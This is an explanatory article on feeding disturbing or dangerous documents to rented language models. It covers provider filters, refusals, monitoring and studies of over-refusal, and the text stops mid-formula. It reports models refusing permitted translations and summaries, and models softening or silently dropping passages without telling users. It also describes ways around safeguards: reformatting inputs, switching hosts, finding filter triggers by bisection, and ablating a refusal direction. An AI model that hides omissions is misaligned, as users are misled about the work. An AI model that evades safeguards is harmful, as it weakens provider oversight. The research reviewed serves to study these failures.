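# Using AI models to process long documents that contain disturbing or dangerous material

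## Who needs models to read harmful documents, and what can stop them

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, can summarize, sort or translate a document of several hundred pages within minutes. Some professions need this for text that is violent, hateful, criminal or technically dangerous. The companies that run the models (providers) build safeguards against misuse, which react partly to the words in the text. A neo-Nazi pamphlet contains the same words whether a recruiter or an archivist uploads it, so the safeguards can also block or distort legitimate work.

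### Four jobs

A content moderator at a social network decides whether posts that users have reported break the platform's rules on threats, hate speech or sexual abuse. A lawyer in a trafficking case has to find every relevant message in a mailbox that the police seized. A historian translating issues of a wartime propaganda newspaper needs the slurs and calls to violence to be as strong in English as in the original. A threat-intelligence analyst, who studies attackers on behalf of the organizations they may attack, summarizes each day's reports on malicious software, along with threads from forums where criminals sell stolen passwords and break-in tools.

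All four have to read large amounts of material. Moderators can face hundreds or thousands of items a day. The lawyer has to read every message, because the decisive one may be the last. If the mailbox holds 50,000 messages of 200 words each, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work. The historian has to see how a phrase changed over years of issues, and the analyst's material is out of date within days. A model can read all of this faster, and can often read languages that nobody on the team knows.

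Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to moderate content over the next few years. It would also cut back on outside moderation firms and was testing tools built on large language models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June, Meta aimed to have AI do more than 90% of the review work for some formats by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). People still write the policies, train the models and make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*.

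How well this works is in dispute. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the change has been a "mess" and that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English. Meta responded that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more real violations. Both accounts could be right, since a good average can hide poor results in particular languages.

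Meta runs its own models and can set their safeguards to suit the work. A law firm or history department usually rents access to a provider's model, which comes with the provider's safeguards.

### What the reading does to people

Protecting people's health is another reason to give this reading to models. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 content moderators recruited through contractors with workers in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material, and about two thirds handled content showing the physical or sexual abuse of children. On standard questionnaires, 48.5% scored above the cutoff for probable depression and 25.9% above the cutoff for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). On average, they reported 13 unwanted memories of work material in the previous two weeks.

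A questionnaire can flag many more people for PTSD than interviewers diagnose. In a second sample, of 19 moderators in the United States, five scored above the questionnaire's cutoff for PTSD, but trained interviewers diagnosed it in only one. The interviewers still rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms far higher than those of 26 data labelers and technical-support workers. The moderators were also about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, though that ratio is rough because the groups were so small.

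It is less clear how much of the damage comes from the content itself. In the larger sample, hours of exposure per day did not predict the severity of moderators' PTSD or depression. Distress over intrusive memories predicted the severity of both, and a poor workplace culture predicted the severity of depression. But exposure may make people ill by causing intrusive memories, and the analysis included all these factors together, so it could have hidden an effect of hours. Earlier surveys by the psychologist Ruth Spence and her co-authors found more distress among moderators with more exposure.

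Moderators' distress seems to depend a great deal on their employer. Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Exposure*, surveyed 134 current and former moderators in Africa and found moderate-to-severe or severe distress in 55% of them. Former moderators were worse off than current ones. In interviews, moderators described low pay, expired work permits and wellness programs that did not help. Spence and Jeffrey DeMarco surveyed 160 moderators at one international company and found moderate to severe distress in just over a quarter of them, according to Middlesex University's *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content* (2025). Both teams used the same ten-question scale. The company employed only about 200 moderators, according to the underlying paper, *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, so the survey reached most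 of them. The African team recruited through flyers in online groups, which may have drawn in people with more to report.

Having a model do the first reading would reduce workers' exposure to disturbing material, but it wouldn't change their pay or quotas. It would also help less if the model declined the worst items, because a person would then have to read them.

### Tokens and the context window

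Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In English, 100 tokens equal about 75 words, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The ratio differs in other languages, so a file in German or Arabic may need more tokens than an English file with the same word count.

The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a working memory, which the instructions, the documents and the model's own answer all share. Anthropic's current models have a window of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. Some older ones have 200,000, which is about 500 pages by the estimate in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*

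The lawyer's ten-million-word mailbox comes to some 13 million tokens, enough to fill even the larger window more than thirteen times. Users can reach other limits before they fill the window. A single request to one of these models can include at most 600 images or PDF pages, which matters for scanned documents, and the answer can run to at most 128,000 tokens. The historian could load half a million words of newspaper text in one request but would get back fewer than 100,000 words of translation. People usually get around these limits by chunking, which means splitting a long file into pieces and processing each one separately, so the safeguards also apply to each piece separately.

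If a text is too long, Anthropic's programming interface, which customers' software uses to send requests, returns an error. A chat application may drop the oldest part of the conversation to make room. Even when a text fits, the model may read it unevenly, because, as Anthropic warns, accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows.

### One file and five safeguards

Suppose the historian sends a 300-page volume of the newspaper to a rented model and asks for a translation.

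A content filter may check the file first. The filter is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and it runs outside the model. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filter on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for selling access to OpenAI's models. This filter checks text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rates the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. A propaganda newspaper would probably fall into the hate category, which covers discriminatory language about race, nationality and religion. For text models, the filter blocks content of medium severity or higher by default. Customers can change that threshold, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off.

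When the filter blocks a prompt, the whole request fails with HTTP error 400, the general code for a bad request. A historian who writes scripts will see that code and a short message, while one who uses a finished application will see whatever its maker chose to display. If the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, so the same volume might fail one day and pass the next. Microsoft also offers classifiers that look for attacks on the model, including instructions that a third party has hidden in a document. These could matter more to the analyst, whose files may contain such instructions as material to study.

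If the volume passes the filter, the model itself may decline the task. Providers train their models to turn down certain requests, and a refusal in the strict sense is a result of that training. The model returns an apology or explanation as ordinary text in place of the translation. Users can influence this behavior only indirectly, by stating their purpose or rewording the instruction. Software that processes hundreds of pages unattended can easily save a refusal as a translation, because both arrive in the same form.

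Even if the model starts translating, a classifier may check its output and block it, because an accurate translation of hate speech is itself hateful text. When Azure OpenAI blocks an answer at this stage, the user usually gets no text, only the label "content_filter" as the reason the answer ended. If the service is streaming the answer (sending it piece by piece as the model writes), the text stops where the filter acted.

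Anthropic's classifiers can stop a response before the model has written anything or partway through. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* calls these stops "refusals" too, although they come from a system separate from the model. The response has a success code but empty or incomplete text, and a field usually names the policy area, such as cyber or biological harm. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless security work can trigger the cyber category, which is a direct concern for the analyst. When a classifier stops an answer midstream, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* advises developers to discard the partial text.

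Anthropic decides what triggers its classifiers, but customers can choose what happens after a request is declined. With an optional setting, the service sends the declined request to another Claude model and names that model in the response. For about an hour, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the substitute. This lets many jobs finish, but the results may be less consistent, because two models may translate different parts of one volume and choose different words for the same slur. A historian who needs uniform wording should record which model produced each page.

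Abuse monitoring comes afterwards, even when the translation arrived intact. The provider keeps or reviews some of the traffic to look for signs of misuse. By default, OpenAI keeps logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, and customers need its approval to have their content left out. Microsoft scores patterns of use, taking into account how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behavior looks intentional. A translator of propaganda will score high on frequency and severity simply by doing the job. AI models do most of the review of flagged material, and employees sometimes read it. The user sees nothing at this stage unless the provider concludes there is abuse. Microsoft then emails the customer and, except in severe or repeated cases, typically gives them a chance to explain.

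Customers also agree to the provider's terms of use, which set out what they may not do with the model. The provider writes these terms, though a large customer may be able to negotiate. The terms cannot block a file by themselves, so providers enforce them through filters and monitoring and, as a last resort, by closing the account. Microsoft can suspend or terminate access for severe or recurring abuse, or when a customer does not deal with a problem it has raised. For a university department with one shared account, that would halt every project on it, including those unrelated to propaganda.

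### How a job fails

From the user's side, these safeguards and the limits on length produce four kinds of failure.

- In an open refusal, the model states that it will not do the task. Anyone who reads the answer can tell.
- In a technical error, the software returns an error code, an empty answer or one that breaks off. The cause may be a filter, or merely a file that is too long. Error 400 can mean either, so a log that records only the number will not tell them apart.
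- Softened output looks like a finished job, but the language is milder than in the source. A translation might turn "vermin" into "undesirable people", or a summary might describe a death threat as a heated exchange.
- In a silent omission, part of the material is missing and nothing marks the gap. The model may have left out a passage, a chat application may have dropped the start of the conversation, or a script may have joined the translated pieces without noticing that one of them came back empty.

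A well-written program can catch most technical errors, and a search for stock phrases of apology will find many open refusals. Softening and omission are harder to catch because the output still reads well. To find every instance, someone has to compare the full output with the original, which for the lawyer's mailbox means the 670 hours of reading that the model was supposed to save. Checking a random sample takes far less time and gives an estimate of how often the model blunts or drops text, but it will probably miss the one message that mattered.

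## Is it harmful to translate, summarize or classify harmful text?

A request can be harmful on its own, as when someone asks how to build a bomb. "Translate this document" is harmless in itself, but the document might be a bomb-making manual. Historians, lawyers, moderators and analysts all make ordinary requests about harmful text. Researchers and developers disagree about whether a model should carry out such requests.

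### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers of language distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. Quotation is a form of mention, so a journalist who quotes a threat isn't threatening anyone.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether language models can distinguish using harmful language from mentioning it. They took hateful or false statements, each paired with a reply arguing against it. Such replies, called counterspeech, often repeat a few words of what they oppose. GPT-4 had the lowest overall error rate of the three OpenAI models tested, but it still mistook 20% (±9 points) of the replies to hate speech for hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation for misinformation.

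The confusion also affected moderation. When asked only to label hate speech, GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 9% of the replies, and the toxicity score from Google's Perspective service wrongly flagged 20%. Such mistakes are serious in moderation because they remove the posts of people who argue against hate. Across hate speech and misinformation together, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had failed to recognize a mention, and 4.5% of the others. Prompts that taught the distinction reduced the errors. These models are several generations old, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

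Translation makes the distinction harder to see. A translator mentions the words of a pamphlet without necessarily endorsing them, but nothing in the finished translation marks it as a quotation. Out of context, it is a pamphlet in another language that someone could print and hand out.

### The argument for stopping

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* that a model should stop when it encounters harmful content. They use the term "in-content harm" for the risk that the model will instead continue with the harmless task and produce harmful output.

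1. Conscientious people judge the material they work on as well as the task. Someone who finds material promoting terrorism in the middle of a routine job should stop and report it.
2. Translators have a professional duty to do this. The code of ethics of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters requires them to refuse texts that could harm the public interest, such as material on weapon production.
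3. People who carry on can face prosecution. A US court convicted Tarek Mehanna of providing material support to al-Qaeda, which included translating extremist books and videos into English for a website.
4. Processing a text can spread dangerous knowledge. If a model translates a guide to bullying from English into French, it can do damage among people who could not read the original.
5. Developers train models to follow human values, so a model should meet the standard of a conscientious person.

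Whether a translation harms the public interest depends on who wants it and why, which weakens the appeal to translators. Courts need translations of seized manuals, and a translator who supplies one is serving the public. The Mehanna case is limited in the same way, because the crime was supporting al-Qaeda and translation was only part of the conduct. A historian who translates the same book for an archive is not supporting the group.

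Still, a human translator usually knows something about the client. A model may have only a file and a one-line instruction, and anything the user adds about their purpose may be false. So the dispute is largely about what a model should assume when it has almost no reliable information about the user.

The point about dangerous knowledge doesn't depend on the client in the same way, since many people could do harm with a working recipe. But it applies to only part of the material. Chu and colleagues borrow the term "information hazard", which means a risk from spreading true information. A racist pamphlet is mostly false and teaches no technique. It can do harm by persuading or humiliating people, but only if someone shows it to them.

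### Nine tasks on 1,357 harmful texts

To test how models handle harmful text, Chu and colleagues had an uncensored model answer harmful questions. They kept the 1,357 answers that OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier, flagged as harmful. These averaged about 311 tokens, or a little over 200 words, and covered ten categories, including hate, self-harm, sexual content and graphic violence, but not child sexual abuse.

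The team paired every text with each of nine tasks and gave the results to nine models, each of which produced 12,213 responses. The Moderation API labeled each response harmful or harmless. On a sample of 600 responses, it agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time. A groundedness score from 1 to 5 measures how much of a harmful response's content came from the user's text.

| Task | What the model had to write | Responses flagged as harmful (average of nine models) | Groundedness |
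|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | A version in traditional Chinese | 51.2% | 4.9 |
| Summarization | A detailed summary in bullet points | 40.0% | 5.0 |
| Explanation | An explanation with examples | 35.2% | 4.9 |
| Story writing | A story based on the text | 32.5% | 4.8 |
| Polishing | A better-written version | 31.9% | 4.9 |
| Extension | Additions to the text | 26.8% | 4.8 |
| Dissemination | Advice on spreading each point to the public | 14.5% | 4.6 |
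| Style writing | Posts about an invented ethnic group in the text's tone and style | 9.5% | 3.0 |
| Topic writing | Posts about the same group on the text's topic | 7.1% | 3.2 |

The models differed widely. Out of nine tasks per text, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a harmful response to 4.035 on average, Qwen3 to 3.942 and Llama 3 to only 0.178. The newest closed models in the test, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, averaged 3.498 and 3.195, while the much older GPT-4 Turbo averaged only 1.905.

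The number of harmful responses also varied with the category of text, averaging 4.8 out of nine for graphic violence and 0.9 for hate. If refusals explain that gap, historians who study propaganda will encounter more of them than historians who study battles.

### A faithful translation counts as a failure

The study used the Moderation API both to select the input texts and to judge the outputs. If a model translates a flagged text faithfully, and the API works as well in Chinese as in English, the API will also flag the translation. So a translation labeled "harmful" in this study may just be an accurate one. The label doesn't show that anyone gained knowledge from the translation or did damage with it.

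A low score is also hard to interpret, because Llama 3 may have refused most of the texts or softened some of them enough that the classifier didn't flag them. Someone translating propaganda would consider either result a failure.

The classifier took some account of context. In one example from Chu and colleagues, it passed a response that listed racist slurs in order to warn against them. But a translation that added such a warning to every paragraph would no longer be faithful.

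The groundedness scores better show how much the models contributed. Translation scored 4.9 out of 5, so nearly all the harmful content came from the user's own file. The tasks that asked for the most new writing had the lowest harmful rates. But the averages hide the most troubling result for anyone who worries about what a model adds. When Gemini 3 Pro wrote posts about the invented ethnic group in the style of the harmful text, 41.4% were harmful. Their groundedness was only 1.8, which means the model mostly wrote the harmful material itself.

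Chu and colleagues say over-refusal could not occur in their study, because texts this severe should not appear even in an explanatory or educational context. This assumes that processing such texts is wrong, which is the point in dispute. The team also tested 184 real posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board, to check that synthetic texts were a fair substitute for real ones, and got nearly the same results. Historians of online extremism collect posts like these and have good reason to want them translated or explained.

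The team also warns that its requests may differ from real ones in tone, length and intent, so the absolute rates should be read with caution. The finding that many models process such text by default is more reliable. The measurements cannot settle whether this is a defect, which depends on the moral argument.

One follow-up experiment suggests that the models can recognize hate speech. The team gave models 94 hate texts and told them to check the content for violations before translating it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful responses fell from 100% to 27.7%, and those of five other models fell below 5%. Chu and colleagues conclude that models often act as "unwitting accomplices" because they do not check by default. But telling a model to look for violations also implies that the user wants it to refuse if it finds any. The result leaves open whether models should refuse to translate hate speech.

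The text around a harmful passage also affects the output. In files of about 1,000 tokens, four models were 29 to 49 percentage points less likely to produce harmful output when all of the text was hateful than when a tenth of it was. A model might therefore process a mailbox of mostly dull messages more readily than a volume of propaganda, even if both contain the same slur. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna, an older open model, produced less harmful output when the harmful passage was in the middle of the file, because they skipped it without telling the user rather than refusing it.

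Filters outside the model can be just as sensitive to surrounding text. With Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter in place, GPT-5.2 produced no harmful translations when the hate texts were submitted alone. The rate rose to 75.5% when the texts were surrounded by ordinary news text. It fell to 3.2% when the filter checked the input in pieces of up to 300 words. OpenAI's Moderation API let far less through, at most 5.3% for any model.

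### An early attempt to train refusal

In *Cross-Task Defense*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had already tried to train models to refuse to process malicious documents, though Chu and colleagues describe the problem as overlooked. Fu's team collected 2,000 such documents, averaging about 700 tokens, and paired each with a refusal. They trained two small open models from Meta, Llama 1 and Llama 2, on 10 to 2,000 of these pairs, mixed with 20,000 ordinary examples so the models would not learn to refuse everything. The tasks were summarization, translation, sentiment analysis, correcting capitalization and judging whether one sentence follows another.

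Training a model to refuse one task also made it refuse others. Llama 1 processed 98% of malicious documents on the other four tasks after training on 10 examples of refusing to summarize, and 22% after training on 2,000. Summarization was the best single task to train on, which fits the same group's earlier finding that it was the least protected.

After training on 1,000 summarization refusals, Llama 1 also refused most harmless documents, summarizing only 22% of ordinary news articles. Llama 2 still summarized 98% of them, but it also still processed 47% of the malicious documents on the other four tasks. Training on more examples did not reliably improve protection, and Llama 2's protection often weakened beyond 500 examples.

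Refusing to correct the capital letters in a burglary guide protects hardly anyone, since the user already has a readable copy. Refusing sentiment analysis is worse for legitimate users, because sentiment analysis is a form of classification, and moderators need models to classify malicious text more than any other kind. Chu and colleagues did not include classification among their nine tasks, so their results don't cover that part of a moderator's job.

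Two years later, refusing harmful documents had not become the norm, judging by the results of Chu and colleagues. OpenAI's written rules now favor processing them.

### The argument for processing

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for model behavior, a model should comply with limited requests to translate, paraphrase, summarize, classify or reformat text that a user supplies, even if it would normally have to decline to produce the result. OpenAI gives this rule its highest level of authority, so developers and users cannot override it. The wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026. They list no change to this rule, but both entries mention small, unspecified edits.

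OpenAI gives three reasons for allowing models to transform harmful text that a user supplies. The user already has the text, so transforming it adds little risk. Simpler tools can already translate, encode or spell-check it. Transforming text also has many legitimate uses, such as content moderation and annotation.

The permission has limits, and several of them affect professional work:

- The model may output only material drawn from the user's input. It may not fill in missing parts, or correct or clarify instructions for harmful acts.
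- The user has to supply the text itself. A title or link is not enough for the model to go and fetch it.
- A good purpose, such as research, does not entitle the user to new harmful material.
- The model may never produce sexual content involving minors, even as a translation. It may discuss abuse factually and without graphic detail.

The ban on sexual content involving minors may prevent the lawyer in the trafficking case from getting a faithful translation of some of the most important evidence. A model could describe a victim's message in general terms, but the exact wording may matter in court.

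The rule applies only to the model. OpenAI notes that it may still block requests or monitor for unusual activity at the system level, partly because the model often lacks the context to judge misuse.

The distinction between use and mention also applies to instructions inside documents. The model should treat quoted text and attached files as information, and follow instructions in them only if the user or developer has authorized it to. If an analyst asks for a summary of a forum post that contains commands, the model should report the commands without obeying them.

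OpenAI had published the permission before it released GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2 was doing roughly what the company's rules require when it translated the harmful texts. Those rules don't justify extending the texts. On that task, the classifier flagged 35.4% of GPT-5.2's responses, although some of these may only have repeated the user's text.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a statement of how the company wants its models to behave. The models may fall short of it, either by refusing a permitted translation or by adding content they should leave out.

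*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and character that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority over its other guidance for Claude.

### Answering the harmless part

A model can also do the safe part of a job and decline the rest. In September 2025 OpenAI changed the refusal style in its rules to "safe completion", which means that a model gives as much help as is safe and focuses more on whether its output is safe than on whether the request sounds dangerous. For example, a model asked to write a recruitment pamphlet for ISIS should decline, but it can explain how such pamphlets work and how to recognize recruitment.

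In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) applied this idea to harmful text inside images. They showed 18 models pictures of written instructions for harmful acts and asked for a description. They argue that this differs from an attack because the request is harmless and does not involve carrying out the instructions, so a model that refuses to describe the picture is over-refusing.

GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the harmful pictures and 0.6% of harmless ones with similar wording. GPT-5 refused only 2.8% of the harmful ones, but Ren and colleagues did not count its answers as successes because nearly all of them described the picture without a suitable warning. Their ideal answer describes the background, font and layout, warns that the text is dangerous, and withholds the harmful words. GPT-5 Nano had the highest rate of safe completions, at only 12.9%.

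DUAL-Bench supports only part of the case for processing harmful text. It counts refusal as an error, but a moderator who needs to read the text in a picture would get little from a description of its font. A translation that leaves out the worst sentences would also be of little use, although a clear note about what is missing would at least keep the user from mistaking it for a complete one.

### Where processing adds capability

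One way to test the two positions on the same cases is to ask what a person can do with the output that they could not do with the file. The likelihood of misuse and the damage it could cause also matter. Output that makes it slightly easier to shoplift is tolerable, but output that makes it slightly easier to produce a nerve agent is not.

#### Summarizing a report on a massacre

A human rights report that describes killings in graphic detail would fall under the Moderation API's category for graphic violence, which covers any text that depicts death or injury in such detail. A model that refused everything in that category could not summarize the report, even though a summary would not teach anyone how to kill and would usually contain less detail than the original. OpenAI's rules allow graphic material in news and historical contexts, and they separately allow models to transform supplied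 text. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that training has to balance safety against usefulness, and they presumably do not want models to refuse such reports, so their argument needs a better test than the category of the text.

#### Translating a weapons manual

The argument for stopping is much stronger when someone asks for a translation of a manual in a language they cannot read, because they do not yet have the knowledge in it. OpenAI's point that the user already has the content is weak in this case, so its argument depends mostly on its other point, that translation tools are widely available. That point is convincing for a simple text in a common language. It is less convincing for a technical manual in a language that ordinary tools handle badly, where a strong model could produce a usable translation instead of a confusing one.

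The ban on correcting harmful instructions is also hard to apply to translation. Translators constantly resolve ambiguities, and in a manual an ambiguous phrase might give a quantity or describe a step. Choosing the reading that works comes close to correcting the instructions. Improving grammar, which OpenAI allows models to do, raises the same problem because it may turn a sentence too garbled to follow into a usable instruction.

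Read literally, the permission makes no exception for the most dangerous weapons, although the model must still refuse if the user reveals an intent to do harm. Its two examples, translating a phrase about buying cannabis into German and converting an alumni directory into a spreadsheet, are mild. For most manuals, the added risk may well be small. But even a small added risk is hard to justify for an anonymous user when the weapon could kill thousands, so the case for stopping seems right.

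#### Merging scattered fragments

Suppose a user has forty forum posts, each with a piece of a method, and asks a model to combine them into one account in the right order. The result could satisfy the rule against adding new material, since every sentence might come from the user's files. But the order is new information, and so is the choice of which posts to believe if they contradict each other. Someone who could not have put the method together alone can now follow it.

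Threat-intelligence analysts routinely do the same when they merge reports to reconstruct how an intrusion happened. An account of which systems the attackers reached, and when, helps defenders and may be of little use to an attacker, but an account complete enough to repeat the intrusion would help an attacker much more. A model can often give analysts what they need by merging the events and leaving the details needed to repeat the intrusion in the original files.

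Chunking makes this hard to supervise. A safeguard that checks each post separately may find no method in any of them, because the danger appears only in the request that combines the posts.

#### Extending a text

If the model continues an unfinished set of instructions or supplies a missing step, the dangerous part comes from the model. Chu and colleagues and OpenAI agree that the model should not do this. It isn't justified by the fact that the user already has the file, because the file did not contain what the model added.

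Legitimate users sometimes want additions too. A historian may ask for notes on the people a pamphlet attacks, or for the origin of a slur. Such notes go beyond the source but do not strengthen its message or help anyone act on it. Filling a gap in a damaged pamphlet is more problematic, because a model that guesses at the missing lines would be writing new propaganda. OpenAI's rules forbid its models to infer missing parts of harmful content. The guess would also be bad for the historian's work, because it could end up in the archive as the original author's words.

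## When the document causes the refusal, and why length matters

A model can refuse a harmless request because of something in the attached file. *COVER* (Sullutrone, Vigliermo and colleagues, 2025) named this context-driven over-refusal. Earlier tests mostly covered refusals caused by the request itself, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

The team distinguishes two errors:

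- In misjudged context, the model mistakes harmless documents for unsafe ones. A user might ask how to make realistic props and supply a guide to making a stage knife, which the model takes for weapon instructions.
- In misjudged intent, the document does contain disturbing or dangerous material, but the model is wrong about the user's purpose or about what the output could do in the world. It might refuse to summarize a gruesome historical account.

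A model that recognized harmful content more accurately would misjudge context less often. It could still misjudge the user's intent after reading the document correctly. Chu and colleagues would call some of the resulting refusals correct.

### Thirteen models and two religious archives

Sullutrone and colleagues measured misjudged intent with a six-step test on English versions of 2,354 hadith texts, which report the words and deeds of the Prophet Muhammad, and 10,000 texts from the Talmud, the central work of rabbinic law. Scholars work with both collections, and both touch on subjects that can set off safeguards, such as warfare and personal conduct.

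1. A small language model wrote three questions about each text.
2. A search program split the texts into passages and found the 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20 passages closest to each question.
3. The Llama Guard 3 filter checked the passages, and the team kept only sets with at least one passage that it labeled unsafe.
4. Thirteen models received these sets with one of eight tasks, including answering the question, summarizing, extracting keywords and translating into Italian.
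5. The team repeated the tasks under three system prompts. A system prompt is a standing instruction from the developer, which people using a finished application usually don't see. One version left it empty, one asked the model to be helpful, respectful and honest, and a strict one also forbade harmful, unethical or toxic output.
6. Each model answered every prompt five times, and the team counted the prompt as refused if any of the five answers was a refusal.

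Models refused 12% of question-answering prompts on average, or 14% when the prompt told them to reason step by step. Refusal rates were much higher for translation. With no system prompt, Llama 2 refused 1% of the questions, 11% of the summaries and 31% of the translations. With the strict prompt, GPT-4o mini refused 78% of the hadith translations, while Gemini 1.5 Flash refused an average of 12% across the two collections.

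These rates are higher than a user would see on a single try. A prompt counted as refused if the model refused it at least once in five answers, so GPT-4o mini's 78% means that between 16% and 78% of its individual answers were refusals. That figure also comes from only 60 prompts. The averages leave out models that refused 3% of prompts or fewer, so they describe only models with a noticeable problem. On the other hand, the team counted only explicit refusals, so a translation that broke off or dropped a sentence passed as a success.

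The system prompt could matter as much as the model. Llama 3 refused no keyword extraction without one and all of it under the strict version. Over all the tasks, refusals rose with strictness for every type of content:

| Llama Guard's label for the passage | No system prompt | Short prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| Specialized advice | 0% | 3% | 32% |
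| Hate | 2% | 17% | 28% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 2% | 7% | 28% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0% | 9% | 28% |

The labels are a filter's estimates for centuries-old texts, so the rows are approximate. Some models also refused less with a system prompt than without one. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused almost 60% of the hadith translations with no system prompt and none with either of the two system prompts. When a finished application refuses a historian's request, its maker's system prompt may be the cause, and the same model might do the job when used directly.

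The team tried to remedy this by telling Llama 3 8B what the texts were, but adding the words "historical and religious" to their description made no significant difference. They tested only three words on one small model, so a fuller account of the project might still help, but the result is a reason not to rely on a short label.

### Why the task matters

Sullutrone and colleagues suggest that safety training covers question answering better than translation, so models learn a clearer boundary for questions. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) looked for the difference inside the model Llama 3.1 8B.

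At each processing step, this model represents a text as a list of 4,096 numbers. The team averaged the lists for harmful requests that the model refused, averaged those for harmless requests that it answered, and subtracted one average from the other to get a "direction" associated with refusal. Removing that direction while the model ran cut its refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, whatever the task.

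The same subtraction for wrongly refused tasks gave a direction that only partly matched the general refusal direction. The similarity between the two was 0.41 at one of the middle layers, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The direction for wrongly refused tasks also changed with the task, for example between translation and sentiment analysis. Removing the general refusal direction therefore weakened proper refusals more than it reduced mistaken ones. A correction fitted to each task eliminated the mistaken refusals and preserved more of the proper ones.

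The evidence comes from one small model and mostly from very short texts. If the result holds for larger models, a provider can't fix refused translations just by making the whole model less cautious. Only someone with access to a model's internals can make such corrections, so customers who rent a model can't.

### What newer models do

The models in COVER date from early 2025 or before, and refusals had already dropped sharply from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Measurements from 2026 are less direct. In tests by Chu and colleagues, OpenAI's classifier flagged 95.6% of Qwen3's Chinese translations of harmful texts and 61.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's. The Qwen3 figure suggests that the classifier recognizes harmful text in Chinese, so Gemini 3 Pro probably refused, softened or cut short many of the translations that were not flagged.

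In November 2026, an audit of claims about watermarks in a commercial model's output found a clear case of misjudged context. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that requests containing nothing worse than grids of digits were refused on Claude Fable 5.1, with "cyber" as the stated category. One grid of forty digits was never refused when written compactly, but was refused 44% of the time when the digits were separated by spaces. The answers were the same in both versions, so the safeguard was probably reacting to the input, though this does not prove it.

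Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 refused none of the grids, and a November recheck using four grids also produced no refusals. The problem may be narrow or already gone. It still matters to a threat-intelligence analyst, whose files are full of number tables, logs and code. Reformatting a harmless table might be enough to avoid a refusal.

### Three paragraphs out of 1,024

A provider's filter can reject a very long request because of one short passage. Potash (2026) encountered this incidentally in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*. Models from six providers played a game of identifying one Wikipedia paragraph among as many as 1,024 by asking yes-or-no questions. The full set of paragraphs totaled about 126,000 tokens.

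Two providers, both hosted in China, rejected some of the prompts. Z.ai rejected every prompt with 1,024 paragraphs as "potentially unsafe or sensitive content". Moonshot rejected most of those, and also prompts with 512 paragraphs, as "high risk". Shorter prompts passed. The error applied to the whole request and did not indicate which paragraph was responsible.

Potash found the paragraphs by bisection, repeatedly splitting the set in half, submitting each half, and keeping the one that failed. Ten rounds are enough to isolate one paragraph among 1,024. Moonshot's filter was inconsistent, rejecting one request ten times in a row after letting the same prompt through twice. Potash therefore treated a single rejection as conclusive but required three passes in a row to count as a pass. Finding all the triggers on Moonshot took 105 calls, which cost little because the provider did not charge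 for rejected requests.

Moonshot's filter reacted to three paragraphs, one each about a class of Taiwanese navy frigates, the purged Chinese intellectual Luo Longji, and Simon Cheng, a Hong Kong activist whom Chinese authorities detained in 2019. On Z.ai, Potash identified only the paragraph about Cheng as a trigger.

The political pattern is plausible but not certain. Potash stopped searching on Z.ai once removing the Cheng paragraph made the set pass, so nobody knows whether Z.ai would also have rejected the other two. The Cheng paragraph, unlike the others, also mentions an accusation of soliciting prostitutes, which he denies, and a filter for sexual content might have caught that. The paragraph passed on Z.ai after Potash deleted the sentence containing the accusation, but that sentence also described Cheng's detention, so the test could not show which of the two caused the rejection.

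Potash expects the same models would process the paragraphs on someone else's servers, since the weights of both are public, but did not test this. If so, a historian of modern China could avoid the problem by running the same model on another host. None of the three paragraphs was graphic or gave instructions for anything, so a user who screened the files only for violence and hate would have missed all three.

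### How the risk grows with the number of documents

Suppose a hard filter rejects a whole request if any document in it is a trigger. If each document has a probability *p* of being a trigger, it has a probability 1 − *p* of being safe. The probability that all *n* documents are safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability that the request fails is

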